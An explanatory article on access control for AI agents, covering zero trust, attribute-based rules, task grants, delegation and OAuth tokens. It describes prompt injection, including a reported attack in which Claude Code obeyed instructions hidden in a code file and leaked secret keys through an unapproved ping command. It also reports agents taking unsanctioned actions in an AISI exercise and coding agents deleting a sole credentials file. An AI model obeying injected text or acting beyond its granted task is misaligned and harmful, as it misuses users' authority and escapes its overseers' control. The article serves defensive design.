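# Access-control policy for autonomous AI agents: rules about tasks, hosts and purposes

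## Network rules, zero trust and the parts of an access decision

Access control is the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which data, machines and services. An organisation sets out its intentions in a policy, and software applies that policy to each request. For decades, requests came from people or from programs with fixed jobs. Organisations now also give credentials to AI agents, which are language models combined with tools. An agent chooses its own steps toward a goal, and it may search a mailbox, run commands on a server or pay a bill in an order nobody specified beforehand. Most of the mechanisms for controlling agents come from older systems for people and ordinary programs, where they are easier to understand.

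### One firewall rule

A firewall is a device or program that sits between two parts of a network and passes or drops the packets travelling between them. A packet is a small unit of data with a header that gives its source and destination addresses. Firewall rules are device-to-device rules, which allow or block traffic according to the machines, addresses, ports or protocols involved. The following rule lets one office computer reach the company's mail server.

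| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 10.20.4.17 | The network address of the office computer |
| Destination | 10.30.1.8 | The network address of the mail server |
| Port | 443 | A numbered entrance on the server, by convention the one for encrypted web traffic |
| Protocol | TCP | The procedure both machines follow so that data arrives complete and in order |
| Verdict | Allow | What the firewall does with a packet that matches |

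The firewall compares each packet's header with the first four fields of a rule. If all four match, it carries out the rule's verdict. Otherwise, it moves to the next rule. A careful administrator ends the list with a rule that blocks any packet the earlier rules did not match. Many firewalls also keep a table of open connections so that a server's replies can come back without a separate rule.

The header contains the sender's address but doesn't show who was using the computer, which program produced the packet or what the request was for. A two-line note to a colleague and a command to delete the whole mailbox both travel from 10.20.4.17 to 10.30.1.8 on port 443, and the rule allows both. Some firewalls also inspect the contents, but they usually can't read encrypted traffic unless the organisation can decrypt it. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published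 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that network analysis tools may be unable to read some, possibly most, of an organisation's traffic. The organisation can still collect the addresses and use them to look for signs of an intruder. However, network identifiers are weak evidence of which machine sent a packet, because attackers can forge some of them.

### From network location to user and device

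Companies have long used firewalls to protect their whole internal network from outsiders. In *BeyondCorp*, an article about Google's own systems, Ward and Beyer (2014) compare this to a medieval castle, where anyone who gets past the drawbridge has ready access to what is inside. An intruder who takes over one computer inside the firewall can move on to others. Security staff call this lateral movement, and Rose and colleagues count it among the biggest challenges for US federal agencies. Home working and cloud services weakened the firewall's protection further by putting staff and applications outside it.

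With its replacement, BeyondCorp, Google assumed that its internal network was as dangerous as the public internet and began moving its corporate applications onto the internet behind an access proxy, a server that receives each request before the application does. Access now depends on the device and the user, and requests from the office network get no extra trust. Google keeps an inventory of the machines it manages and gives each one a digital certificate that identifies it. Users sign in with two separate credentials and receive a short-lived token. Software also assigns a trust level to each user and device, and a laptop without recent security patches, for example, may drop to a lower level.

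Ward and Beyer describe an engineer opening Google's internal code-review site from a laptop, perhaps on a coffee shop's Wi-Fi. The laptop presents its certificate to the proxy. The proxy finds no token for the user, so it redirects the engineer to the sign-on system, and the request comes back with both a certificate and a token. An access control engine then checks that the user belongs to the engineering group, that the device is managed and in good standing, and that the user and device each have a high enough trust level. If any check fails, the engine denies access. It repeats the checks on every request and can set different requirements for different actions, which a firewall rule with five fields cannot do. For example, reading an entry in the bug tracker might have looser requirements than changing one.

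The general name for this approach is zero trust, a term John Kindervag coined while at the research firm Forrester. Its premise, in the words of Rose and colleagues, is that trust "is never granted implicitly but must be continually evaluated". Firewalls remain in use, and Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run them alongside zero trust for an indefinite period.

### Enforcement points and decision points

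Zero trust systems separate two jobs that a simple firewall does in one place. An enforcement point intercepts each request, and a decision point checks it against the policy and returns a decision for the enforcement point to carry out. At Google, the proxy is the enforcement point and the access control engine is the decision point. Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues (2016), in a second *BeyondCorp* article, describe the engine's output as a yes or no. Several gateways can query the same engine (Cittadini, Beyer and Saltonstall, 2016), so administrators can change a rule for all of them in one place.

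Rose and colleagues trace a request in more detail, from an employee's laptop to a human resources database:

1. A small program on the laptop takes the request and forwards it to the policy administrator, the part of the decision point that handles communication.
2. The policy administrator passes it to the policy engine, the part that decides.
3. If the engine approves, the administrator sets up a channel between the laptop and a gateway directly in front of the database. It may send both ends an address, a port and a session key for the purpose.
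4. The laptop and the gateway connect, and encrypted data begins to flow.
5. The channel closes when the work is finished, or earlier if the administrator cuts it off, for instance after a time-out or a failed attempt to sign in again.

The gateway and the program on the laptop together make up the enforcement point. The database communicates only with the gateway, so a laptop that skips the procedure cannot reach the database.

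To make a decision, the engine needs facts that are not in the request. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, call the source of those facts a policy information point. In the human resources example, one system might report whether the laptop has its patches, and another might report the employee's department. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023) adds the sensitivity of the resource, the user's location and whether the user is behaving consistently. If any of these records is wrong or out of date, the engine can apply a good rule and still make the wrong decision.

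Google's engine checks every request, whereas in the database example the approved laptop gets a channel and can keep sending traffic through it without a new decision, unless the policy requires one. Rose and colleagues compare the area behind an enforcement point to an airport's departure area, where everyone has passed the security checkpoint and the checkpoint no longer controls what they do. They recommend making the area behind the enforcement point as small as possible by moving that point closer to the resource.

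### Complete mediation, least privilege and default deny

Engineers judge access-control designs by a standard that dates from 1975. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, by Saltzer and Schroeder, pictured protection as a wall around each object, with a guarded door. It listed eight design principles, three of which appear in nearly all later work on access control.

Complete mediation means that the system checks authority for every access to every object, including easily forgotten accesses during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by storing the result of an earlier check, because someone's authority may have changed in the meantime. An open channel to a database likewise relies on the check made when it was opened.

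Under least privilege, every program and user works with the smallest set of privileges that will complete the job. The main benefit is that an accident or error does less damage. Investigators also have fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege.

Default deny, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "fail-safe defaults", means that nobody has access until a rule grants it. They argued that a mistake in a list of what is permitted tends to shut out someone who should have access, and that person complains, whereas a mistake in a list of what is forbidden tends to let someone in, and nobody notices in normal use.

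In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, Smith (2012) counted least privilege among the staples of information security but complete mediation among the principles that had "failed to thrive".

### The decision as a Boolean function

A policy also needs a way to specify who may do what. The simplest is the access-control list, in which each object has a list of the people who may use it and what each may do. The owner decides in advance whom to add, and each entry stays until someone removes it. The NIST guide warns that users accumulate privileges when nobody removes old entries.

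Role-based access control assigns privileges to roles, such as manager or analyst, and people get the privileges of the roles they hold. When someone changes jobs, an administrator can change their role instead of editing many access lists. Roles become hard to manage when a decision depends on several conditions at once. Suppose a hospital lets staff open medical records only at certain sites and only after recent privacy training. With roles alone, it would need a separate role for each combination of job, site and training status, a problem administrators call "role explosion".

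Attribute-based access control removes the need for those extra roles. An attribute is a recorded fact about a principal, resource, action or host that a rule can test, and a principal is a person, agent or service whose authority counts in the decision. The system looks up the attributes when the request arrives and tests them against the rules. Let *p* be the principal, *a* the action, *r* the resource and *e* the environment, meaning circumstances such as the time or the current threat level. The NIST guide has an example in which nurse practitioners in a cardiology department may view the records of heart patients. With one environment condition added for illustration, the rule looks like this:

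R₁(*p*, *a*, *r*, *e*) = (job of *p* is nurse practitioner) AND (department of *p* is cardiology) AND (*a* is view) AND (*r* is a heart patient's record) AND (threat level in *e* is normal)

R₁ is true or false for any given request, which makes it a Boolean function. A policy with *n* such rules permits a request if at least one of them is true:

permit(*p*, *a*, *r*, *e*) = R₁ OR R₂ OR … OR Rₙ

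The formula denies access by default, since its result is false when no rule applies. It also covers the two older methods, which the NIST guide treats as special cases. An access-control list tests only the identity of *p*, and role-based control tests only the role. Under the full formula, a new nurse in the department needs the right attributes but no new rule.

Many policies also contain prohibitions D₁ to Dₘ. If prohibitions take priority, the formula becomes:

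permit(*p*, *a*, *r*, *e*) = (R₁ OR … OR Rₙ) AND NOT (D₁ OR … OR Dₘ)

Missing attributes create the same asymmetry that worried Saltzer and Schroeder. If the system treats any test of a missing attribute as false, a permission that depends on that attribute does not apply, and the request is refused. A prohibition that depends on it does not apply either, so the request may go through.

The device's state can belong to more than one part of this scheme. Rose and colleagues treat the user, application and device together as the subject of a request, while other designs count the device as part of the environment. This choice matters less than whether the rule can use the device's state.

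Some decision points replace the list of conditions with a score. They give each fact a weight, add up the result and permit the request if the total passes a threshold. The answer is still yes or no, but it is harder to tell afterwards which fact decided it. Decision points also differ in whether they consider earlier requests. Rose and colleagues describe a human resources employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. Each request is within the employee's role, so a system that judges requests one at a time may miss the change. A system that considers recent history can raise an alert.

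### An AI agent at work

A language model takes in text and produces text, and it cannot open a mailbox by itself. An AI agent therefore needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its context (the text the model works from) and carries out its tool calls. A tool call is a request by the model to run a named operation with given arguments, such as sending an email to a certain address. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, describe an agent as a model that calls tools repeatedly in a loop. One of their examples is a user who asks for mentions of some event in recent emails, with a summary in a text file. A run might go as follows:

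1. The harness gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools.
2. The model produces a tool call to search the mailbox for the name of the event. The harness runs the search with the user's credentials and adds the results to the context.
3. The model picks out three messages and asks for their full text, which the harness fetches.
4. The model writes a summary and produces a call to save it as a file. The harness saves it.
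5. The model produces a closing message with no tool call in it, and the loop ends.

Nobody programmed this sequence. With a different set of search results the model might have searched again, or opened ten messages instead of three.

One of the three messages might tell the reader to forward all recent invoices to an outside address. This is prompt injection, which means placing text in material the agent reads in order to redirect what it does. It can work because the model receives the user's request and the stranger's email in a single stream, with nothing that reliably separates instructions from data. If the model complies, it produces a call to send email, and the harness carries it out with the user's credentials. If the agent runs on the office computer from the firewall example, the call goes to the usual mail server on the usual port, so the firewall allows the connection whether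 or not the email should be sent.

Attacks of this kind have worked on commercial products. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)*, a position paper by security researchers from Google, several universities and other organisations, describes one against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The attacker hid instructions in a code file. Claude Code followed them and read secret keys from a file on the developer's machine. It then ran *ping*, a command that normally tests whether another machine is reachable, and sent the keys out by including them in the machine name to look up. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but *ping* was on the list of commands that needed none.

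In a 2020 discussion of automated security tools, Rose and colleagues warned that an attacker might trick a software agent into performing a task that the attacker had no privilege to perform.

Telling the model to ignore every instruction it comes across would not solve the problem, because agents need some of them. An agent can only learn to use a tool, for example, if the tool's documentation can change what the agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish useful instructions from attacks by where the text came from and how far it changes the task. Training can make a model better at telling them apart but can't guarantee that it will always be right, and the researchers note that an attacker can exploit the one case in a hundred that a 99 per cent reliable check gets wrong.

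*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues for treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. A reference monitor, which combines the roles of decision point and enforcement point, would check each file access, command, network message and change to stored data before it happens. An authorised user, an administrator or the application's developer would set the policy, and nothing in an email or web page could expand the permissions it grants.

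## What a rule for an agent must cover that a device rule does not

Suppose a company's AI agent pays supplier invoices. The agent runs on a server at 10.20.4.30 and sends payments through a payment service at 10.30.1.9. One firewall rule can permit that connection, but a rule for the agent needs many more fields. The table below lists them with invented values.

| Field | Device rule | Agent rule |
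|---|---|---|
| Requester | Source address 10.20.4.30 | The invoice agent, acting for a named accounts clerk |
| Host | No field beyond the address | A company server with current security patches |
| Task | No field | Pay invoice 4471, which a manager has approved |
| Operation | Any traffic on port 443 | Create one payment |
| Target | Destination address 10.30.1.9 | The supplier's account in the payment service |
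| Arguments | No field | The supplier and amount shown on the invoice |
| Business purpose | No field | Settle an existing debt |
| Earlier steps | At most, whether a connection is already open | Whether anyone has paid this invoice, and what data the agent has read |
| Expiry | When an administrator removes the rule | When the payment goes through, or after ten minutes |
| Verdict | Allow or block | Allow, refuse or ask a person |

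The right-hand column describes a task grant, the limited authority an agent receives for one task, with its conditions and expiry. The business purpose is the organisation's reason for the access. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the network company Cloudflare, gives the example of a grant to read three named database tables for ten minutes. Before each action, the system checks the operation, the resource, the recipient and any arguments that affect how far the action reaches. Somebody has to write the grant, or software has to derive it from the user's stated goal.

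OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, lists what an access request should establish: who is acting, on whose behalf, for what purpose and within what bounds, and how another system can verify all this. The firewall rule covers only who is acting, which it identifies by address.

### The agent chooses its route at run time

A hypothetical case from the same guide shows most clearly why a rule needs a task field. An invoice agent discovers that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but the renewal is outside the agent's task because signing a contract has legal consequences.

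An employee would recognise a new commitment and refer it to someone else. Conventional payment software would stop, since a renewal does not fit its rules. The agent may infer that the renewal helps with its task and attempt the payment. Suppose the payment service applies this rule:

permit = (requester is the invoice agent) AND (operation is pay) AND (vendor is approved) AND (amount is within the limit)

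All four conditions are true for the renewal, so the payment goes through. One more condition would stop it:

AND (payment settles the invoice named in the task grant)

To test that condition, the payment service needs a reliable record of which invoice the agent is working on and who approved it. The condition can still allow a bad renewal. If the signing company had sent an invoice for the next year, the result would depend on whether the approver had authority to renew the contract. OpenAI recommends limiting the agent's authority to the task and requiring independent approval for new commitments, so that routine invoices can proceed.

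The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has reported a real case of agents' access exceeding their authority. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with deliberately open internet access. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. No agent escaped the isolated test environment, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI had switched off some of the models' safety filters and could not say how likely such behaviour is under other conditions. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, as opposed to a containment failure, in which the agent defeats a security control.

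Agents also exceed their authority on routine tasks. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave harmless tasks to four programming agents over about 7,500 runs. In one task, the user asked the agent to tidy a folder that contained some rubbish and a file with an old-looking name, which held the only copy of the credentials for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted that file. The researchers count an action as overeager if the request did not authorise it, even implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive location. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it.

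### Borrowed authority and the confused deputy

An agent can also use a person's full authority for a purpose that person did not intend. The classic account of this problem, Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), predates AI agents. It describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory called SYSX. The compiler stored statistics about its use in the same directory, so staff gave it permission to write to files there. Users could name a file to receive debugging output.

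The company's billing file was in SYSX too. A user who had learned its name entered it as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, which it did, so the compiler overwrote the billing records.

Hardy considered making the compiler reject certain file names, but users sometimes had good reasons to write to other directories, even SYSX, and programmers would have had to update the list whenever someone added a sensitive file. The underlying fault was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and had no way to specify which applied to a given file. Tymshare added a way to switch between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The user would supply a capability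 for the output file, so a user without access to the billing file could not make the compiler write to it.

An agent that obeys a stranger's email and forwards the user's invoices repeats this accident, because it uses the user's authority to send them to an address given in the email. The stranger also has more influence than the Tymshare user had. The compiler ran a fixed program and took only a file name from outside, while a stranger can persuade an agent by email to perform an operation that was never part of its job.

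Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a remedy based on the chain of delegation. A person may delegate to one agent, which delegates to another. If *A*₀ is the set of things the person may do, and *A*₁ to *A*ₙ are the sets delegated to the agents, the last agent's authority is:

effective authority = *A*₀ ∩ *A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

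The symbol ∩ means that only permissions present in every set remain. Taking the intersection would have protected Tymshare's billing file, because the user had no right to write to it. It would not necessarily stop the invoices from being forwarded, because the user and the agent are both allowed to send email and the stranger is not in the chain. The intersection excludes sending email only if someone has left that permission out of the agent's set because the task does not need it.

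### Permitted steps with a forbidden result

Permissions that are harmless separately may be dangerous together. For example, an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies needs to read sensitive records, and it may also have a tool that sends messages outside the company. An administrator could reasonably approve either permission alone, but an agent with both can send the records to outsiders.

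OpenAI uses a similar agent to show the limits of human approval. A person who must approve each outgoing message can stop a bad one, but the agent has already read the records and may have another permitted way to send them out. A tool that runs system commands is a common example, because it can bypass controls on the other tools when the agent's internet access is unrestricted. OpenAI therefore recommends testing combinations of tools as well as single tools. Twenty tools form 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and longer sequences and different orders of steps add more combinations to test.

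Conventional programs can also combine permissions badly, but their developers choose the sequence of actions in advance and can review it. An agent's sequence may depend on an email it reads while working. A rule that accounts for what the agent has already read can block a message to an outsider while leaving the permissions to read and to send available for other work.

### Instructions in the prompt

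The easiest way to limit an agent is to write the limit in its prompt, such as "never send data to third parties". Such instructions affect behaviour. Qu and colleagues wrote two versions of each task, identical except that one stated what the user had authorised. In the paired tests, Claude Code's rate of out-of-scope actions was zero with the statement and 17.1 per cent without it. Removing the statement raised the rate by between 11.9 and 17.2 percentage points on every model that the researchers compared across products.

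The statement is not an enforced limit, even though the rate was zero in one set of tests. It made the model less likely to choose certain commands, but it would not have stopped a command that the model did choose. The tests also used ordinary requests from users who meant no harm. An attacker could use prompt injection to override the statement, and Silverlock does not count a limit that can be overridden by persuasion as a boundary.

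The software around the model made a large difference in the same experiment. OpenHands, which stops to ask before continuing, had overeager rates of 0.2 to 4.5 per cent, depending on the model. The other three products had looser permissions, and their rates ranged from 5.4 to 27.7 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.1 per cent in one product to 27.7 per cent in another, so the model's training alone cannot explain the difference. Some of the gap may reflect less work, since an agent that stops to ask has fewer chances to go wrong and the overeager rate does not depend on whether the agent finished the task.

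An enforced limit also works when the agent's instructions fail. In another of OpenAI's cases, a developer asks a programming agent to fix a bug, but the code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved component and disable a security test. The repository's rules block unsafe changes, and the agent is allowed to propose a fix but not to merge it into the main code. An agent that follows the planted instructions can waste time or propose something harmful, but the change does not reach the live system.

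### Whether existing permissions already solve the problem

A sceptical administrator could object that none of this requires a new kind of policy. Applications already distinguish reading from sending, and a payment service can enforce a spending limit. Attribute-based rules can test any recorded fact, so the task, the purpose, the person behind the request and the agent's recent history could all be attributes. The extra condition in the invoice example is an ordinary Boolean test.

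Tallam gives five reasons why existing policy engines are insufficient:

1. They judge one request at a time and cannot assess a plan before it starts.
2. They assume a single requester and lose the chain of delegation behind it.
3. They have no built-in way to give an agent a reduced version of someone else's authority.
4. They keep no memory of earlier requests.
5. They return only yes or no, when the right response may be to change the arguments or ask a person.

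Several of these gaps are smaller than they look. An identity system can pass the whole delegation chain to the policy engine as an attribute, and a rule can check every member of the chain. When the engine refuses a request, the enforcement point can ask a person for approval. An agent's plan is a doubtful basis for permission because the agent may change it after reading its first search result, and each action would still need its own check.

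Rules that depend on what an agent has already done are harder to enforce. Another program can record that the agent has read confidential data and report this in the next request, but Tallam regards this as a source of errors and delay. For example, if an agent reads a protected file and sends a message at almost the same time, the policy engine may approve the message before the record of the read arrives. Tallam tested only the core of a proposed replacement, which made decisions in a few millionths of a second, and did not run it against live agents.

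The objection is largely right about the language of rules, and Tallam also suggests keeping an existing policy language for the part of the decision that concerns a single request. The objection is weaker on the facts those rules need. Many organisations do not have a trustworthy record of an agent's current task, and an agent's own description of its purpose is poor evidence because injected text can change it. Some purposes are also hard to reduce to a database field, and Google's Beyond Zero puts a reasoning engine behind each decision. Silverlock also notes that existing accounts for software often come with broad permissions and keys that remain valid long after a short task ends.

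### Agent security as a networking problem

If an agent cannot be trusted to follow its rules, something outside it must enforce them. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the network is the natural place to do this, because network engineers have spent decades controlling communication between machines that do not trust each other. In the proposed design, a separate program called a sidecar runs next to each agent and intercepts its outside actions. The sidecar can allow an action, remove sensitive data from it, refuse it or ask the user. A central system that the agent cannot reach supplies the rules.

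The end-to-end argument, a well-known principle of network design, favours putting a function at the endpoints when only they can perform it correctly and completely. Critics of the proposal could conclude from this that security belongs in the agent or the application. Tran and colleagues reply that the agent is the relevant endpoint here, and that an agent open to manipulation cannot reliably block its own leaks.

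That reply is a good reason to move enforcement out of the agent, but it doesn't have to move to the network. The payment service is also an endpoint, and it can look up the invoice. OpenAI advises placing controls as close as possible to the effect they limit, which for payments means the payment system. The sidecar also does more than a typical network device, since it intercepts tool calls, file access and use of the agent's memory as well as network traffic.

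A conventional network control would miss much of this because it can usually observe a request's destination but often not the recipient or operation, as Silverlock notes. The difference between what an enforcement point can observe and the business action in the policy is called the semantic gap. Tran and colleagues also acknowledge that control over connections can keep an agent away from an unapproved service but cannot stop it from sharing too much information with an approved one.

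Tran and colleagues try to cover what device rules leave out by using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on who sends it, who receives it, whom it concerns, what type of information it is and on what terms it travels. Sharing medical details may be appropriate in a health application but not in a restaurant booking. In their reference design, a sidecar would check the sender, recipient, task and data labels at each step. Where fixed rules are not enough, a separate component would interpret the context, but an attacker may be able to mislead it through information the agent supplies. They report no measurements of the design, so its error rate is unknown.

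### Device-style rules that remain useful

*Agent Gateway Policy Control Model* (Zhao, Pang and Zhang, 2026) takes a narrower approach. It describes rules for a gateway that handles agents' communication with other agents, tools and models. Zhao, Pang and Zhang, who work at the telecoms company China Unicom, submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, but it is a work in progress and not a standard. The draft concentrates on four kinds of rule and does not govern an agent's reasoning, planning or choice of tools.

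| Kind of rule | Example | Usual place of enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Outside agents may not contact a critical internal agent | The gateway, with network rules where addresses are enough |
| Traffic | Agent A may use at most 10 megabits per second | The network |
| Usage | A trial service may call a model only a set number of times | The gateway |
| Path | Traffic that cannot tolerate delay takes a private route | The network |

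The traffic limit shows how an agent rule becomes a device rule. The gateway's software first finds Agent A's current connection, which in the draft's example uses the address 192.0.2.18, source port 45020 and a particular network interface. It then limits traffic that matches those values. The agent may later reconnect from another address or share one with other agents, so Zhao and colleagues prohibit treating an agent as permanently equivalent to an address. An operator also cannot claim to control one agent through the network unless the network can separate that agent's traffic from other agents' traffic. If the link between an agent and its address is missing or out of date, the draft recommends that access rules be able to block the traffic.

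An access rule in the draft has a source, a destination and an action such as permit or deny. The source can be a class of task and the destination can be a tool, so an operator could let invoice tasks reach the payment service and block all other tasks. Such a rule is more precise than a firewall rule, but it has no field for the invoice number, the amount or the reason for the payment, so it would permit the subscription renewal.

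Limits on destinations still reduce the harm an agent can do after other controls fail. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after its incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI resumed most evaluation work after it tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and reassessed the design of its tests. But if an agent needs to download tools from a site where anyone can also post messages, a list of approved sites alone would let it do both.

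## Identifying the agent, the person it acts for and its task

The rule for paying invoice 4471 applies to one agent, acting for one accounts clerk, on one task. The payment service receives only a network request, so it needs evidence of which software sent the request, who started the work and what the work is.

OpenAI treats an agent's identity as a combination of facts instead of a single credential. For the invoice agent, the main ones might look like this:

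| Fact | Example | Possible evidence | Risk if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Version 3.2 of the invoice agent | A bill of materials, which lists the software's components and their origins | An altered version looks the same as the approved one |
| Running instance | The copy that started at 09:14 on one server | A credential for that process alone | Staff cannot tell which copy misbehaved |
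| Initiating person or service | The accounts clerk | The company's sign-on system | The agent may do things the clerk may not |
| Task | Pay invoice 4471 | A record that trusted software creates when the task starts | Any payment within the agent's general limits looks legitimate |

Sign-in shortcuts leave some of these facts out of the records. If the agent signs in with the clerk's password, the payment records show only the clerk. If every agent uses one service account, the records show the account but not the clerk or the task.

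Authentication proves an identity, and authorization decides what that identity may do. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) warn that people often conflate the two. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request. The review also separates the user from the organisation that runs the agent, because their permissions can differ. A user may ask for something the organisation prohibits, and the organisation may connect the agent to tools that this user is not allowed to use.

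### A credential from dispatch to payment

OAuth is a family of standards that lets one program use part of a person's account on another service without knowing the password. An authorization server issues the program an access token, a string that the program includes in its requests. Access tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

Two additions to OAuth make tokens more suitable for agents. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a standard from 2020, define how a program can trade one token for another. Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, a standard from 2023, tie a token to a cryptographic key. Silverlock uses both in the Cloudflare design, and for the invoice agent the steps might be as follows:

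1. The clerk starts the task. The decision point works out the most that this task may do and how long it may last.
2. The harness creates a private key for signing and a public key that others can use to check the signatures. It keeps the private key away from the model.
3. The harness sends the authorization server a subject token, which identifies the clerk, and an actor token, which identifies the agent. The request also specifies the payment service and the permission the agent needs, and includes a proof signed with the private key.
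4. The authorization server checks the tokens, the proof and its own policy. It then issues a new token for the payment service that lasts ten minutes and is bound to the public key.
5. The model produces a tool call to pay the invoice. The harness checks the call against the task grant and sends the request with the token and a fresh proof.
6. The payment service checks the token and the proof, and then applies its own rules about payments.

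The new token consists of named statements called claims. The authorization server can sign them so that the payment service will notice any alteration.

| Claim | Example value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| sub | The accounts clerk | The person whose authority the agent is using |
| act | The invoice agent | Whoever is acting for that person now |
| aud | The payment service | The service that should accept the token |
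| scope | Create payments | What the token permits |
| exp | 09:24 | When the token stops working |
| cnf | A fingerprint of the public key | The key whose private half the sender must hold |

### What token exchange leaves out

The "act" claim keeps the clerk and the agent separate, which Jones and colleagues call delegation. If the harness sends only the clerk's token in step 3, the result is impersonation. The payment service then receives a token that identifies only the clerk, so it cannot distinguish the agent's payments from the clerk's own. The clerk's original token can also include a "may_act" claim that names who may act for the clerk. The authorization server can then refuse an exchange by an agent that the claim doesn't name.

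If the invoice agent hands part of the work to a second agent, the second agent's token can record the first one inside its own "act" claim, and longer chains nest in the same way. However, the standard treats earlier actors as a history of the request and requires a service to ignore them when it decides on access. A company that wants to check every member of the chain must therefore do so before the authorization server issues the token, or supply the chain to the decision point in some other form.

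A careless token exchange can also grant too much access. If the agent needs to read the ledger and create payments, its harness might request "read" and "create" for both services at once. That request covers all four combinations of permission and service, including creating ledger entries, which the agent doesn't need to do. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this.

An exchange also does not link the old token to the new one. If the company closes the clerk's account at 09:16, the agent's token may keep working until 09:24 unless the company has added a way to cancel it. This is one reason to keep tokens short-lived, and an example token in the standard lasts one minute.

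The larger omission is the task, since none of the claims in the table mentions invoice 4471. A company could add a claim for the task number, but the payment service would need a way to interpret the number and find the matching task grant. Silverlock notes that neither OAuth standard defines a task template (a reviewed description of what one kind of task may do).

### What a key proves about a request

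With DPoP, a stolen token is useless without the private key. The harness signs a new proof for each request. The proof contains the time, a unique identifier, a fingerprint of the token, the web address and the HTTP method, such as GET to fetch data or POST to submit it. The payment service checks that the signature matches the key in the token and that the address and method match the request. To stop an attacker from reusing a proof, the service can reject any proof that is old or repeats an identifier.

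The proof does not cover the body of the request, where a tool's arguments usually are. It also leaves out the query, the part of a web address after the question mark. For example, these two requests could carry the same proof:

| Part of the request | Intended payment | Altered payment | Covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | POST | POST | Yes |
| Address | The payments page | The payments page | Yes |
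| Recipient | The approved supplier | A stranger | No |
| Amount | €900 | €9,000 | No |

Fett and colleagues left the request body out of the proof to keep DPoP simple, and rely on the encrypted connection to prevent changes in transit. Encryption doesn't protect against a fault in the harness that changes the amount after the policy check. In Silverlock's remedy, the harness freezes the complete request, checks that version and sends it unchanged. Developers can also add information to the proof, such as a fingerprint of the body.

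Neither remedy stops prompt injection. An attacker who gets the model to pay a stranger doesn't need to steal the token, because the harness will sign a valid proof for any call it sends. Agents that run their own code add another risk. Fett and colleagues warn that DPoP no longer guarantees security once an attacker can run code in the client's environment. Even if the attacker cannot copy the private key, the code may be able to use it to sign new proofs. A harness therefore needs to keep the key out of reach of any commands the model runs.

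Some research systems tie authority to the operation itself. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), describes one called SUDP, in which the user approves a standardised description of a single operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials, checks the approval and carries out the matching operation, so the agent never receives a credential it could use for something else.

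### Effective authority as an intersection

In step 1, the decision point has to work out the most that the task may do. The intersection of authorities along a delegation chain, which Tallam proposed, does not include the task. Silverlock's version starts from the task template. It intersects the template with the authority of the initiating person and the agent service, and then applies the policies of whoever owns the data or service:

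effective authority = *T* ∩ *P* ∩ *S* ∩ *R*

Here *T* is what the task template allows, *P* is what the initiating person may do, *S* is what the agent service may do and *R* is what the resource owners permit. Suppose the four sets for the invoice task are:

- *T* = {read invoice, create payment, read bank details, email supplier, cancel payment}
- *P* = {read invoice, create payment, read bank details, email supplier, edit supplier record}
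- *S* = {read invoice, create payment, read bank details, cancel payment, edit supplier record}
- *R* = {read invoice, create payment, email supplier, cancel payment, edit supplier record}

The calculation takes three steps:

- *T* ∩ *P* = {read invoice, create payment, read bank details, email supplier}
- *T* ∩ *P* ∩ *S* = {read invoice, create payment, read bank details}
- *T* ∩ *P* ∩ *S* ∩ *R* = {read invoice, create payment}

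Each set removes one operation. The clerk may edit supplier records, but paying an invoice does not require it. The template allows the agent to cancel a payment, but this clerk cannot. The agent service may not send email, and the owner of the supplier database does not let agents read bank details. The payment service can still look up the account number, so the agent can pay the supplier without seeing it.

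Real permissions also have limits on their arguments. If the clerk may pay up to €5,000 and the agent service up to €2,000, the lower limit applies. This sets a ceiling for the whole task. The agent can ask for less authority, but it needs a new task to get more.

Scheduled work runs without a user present. Silverlock's example is an agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary for the finance team. A scheduler starts the agent using authority that a person granted in advance, and the company has to decide whose authority to use. If it picks an administrator who can do almost anything, *P* removes almost nothing and the template has to provide most of the restrictions.

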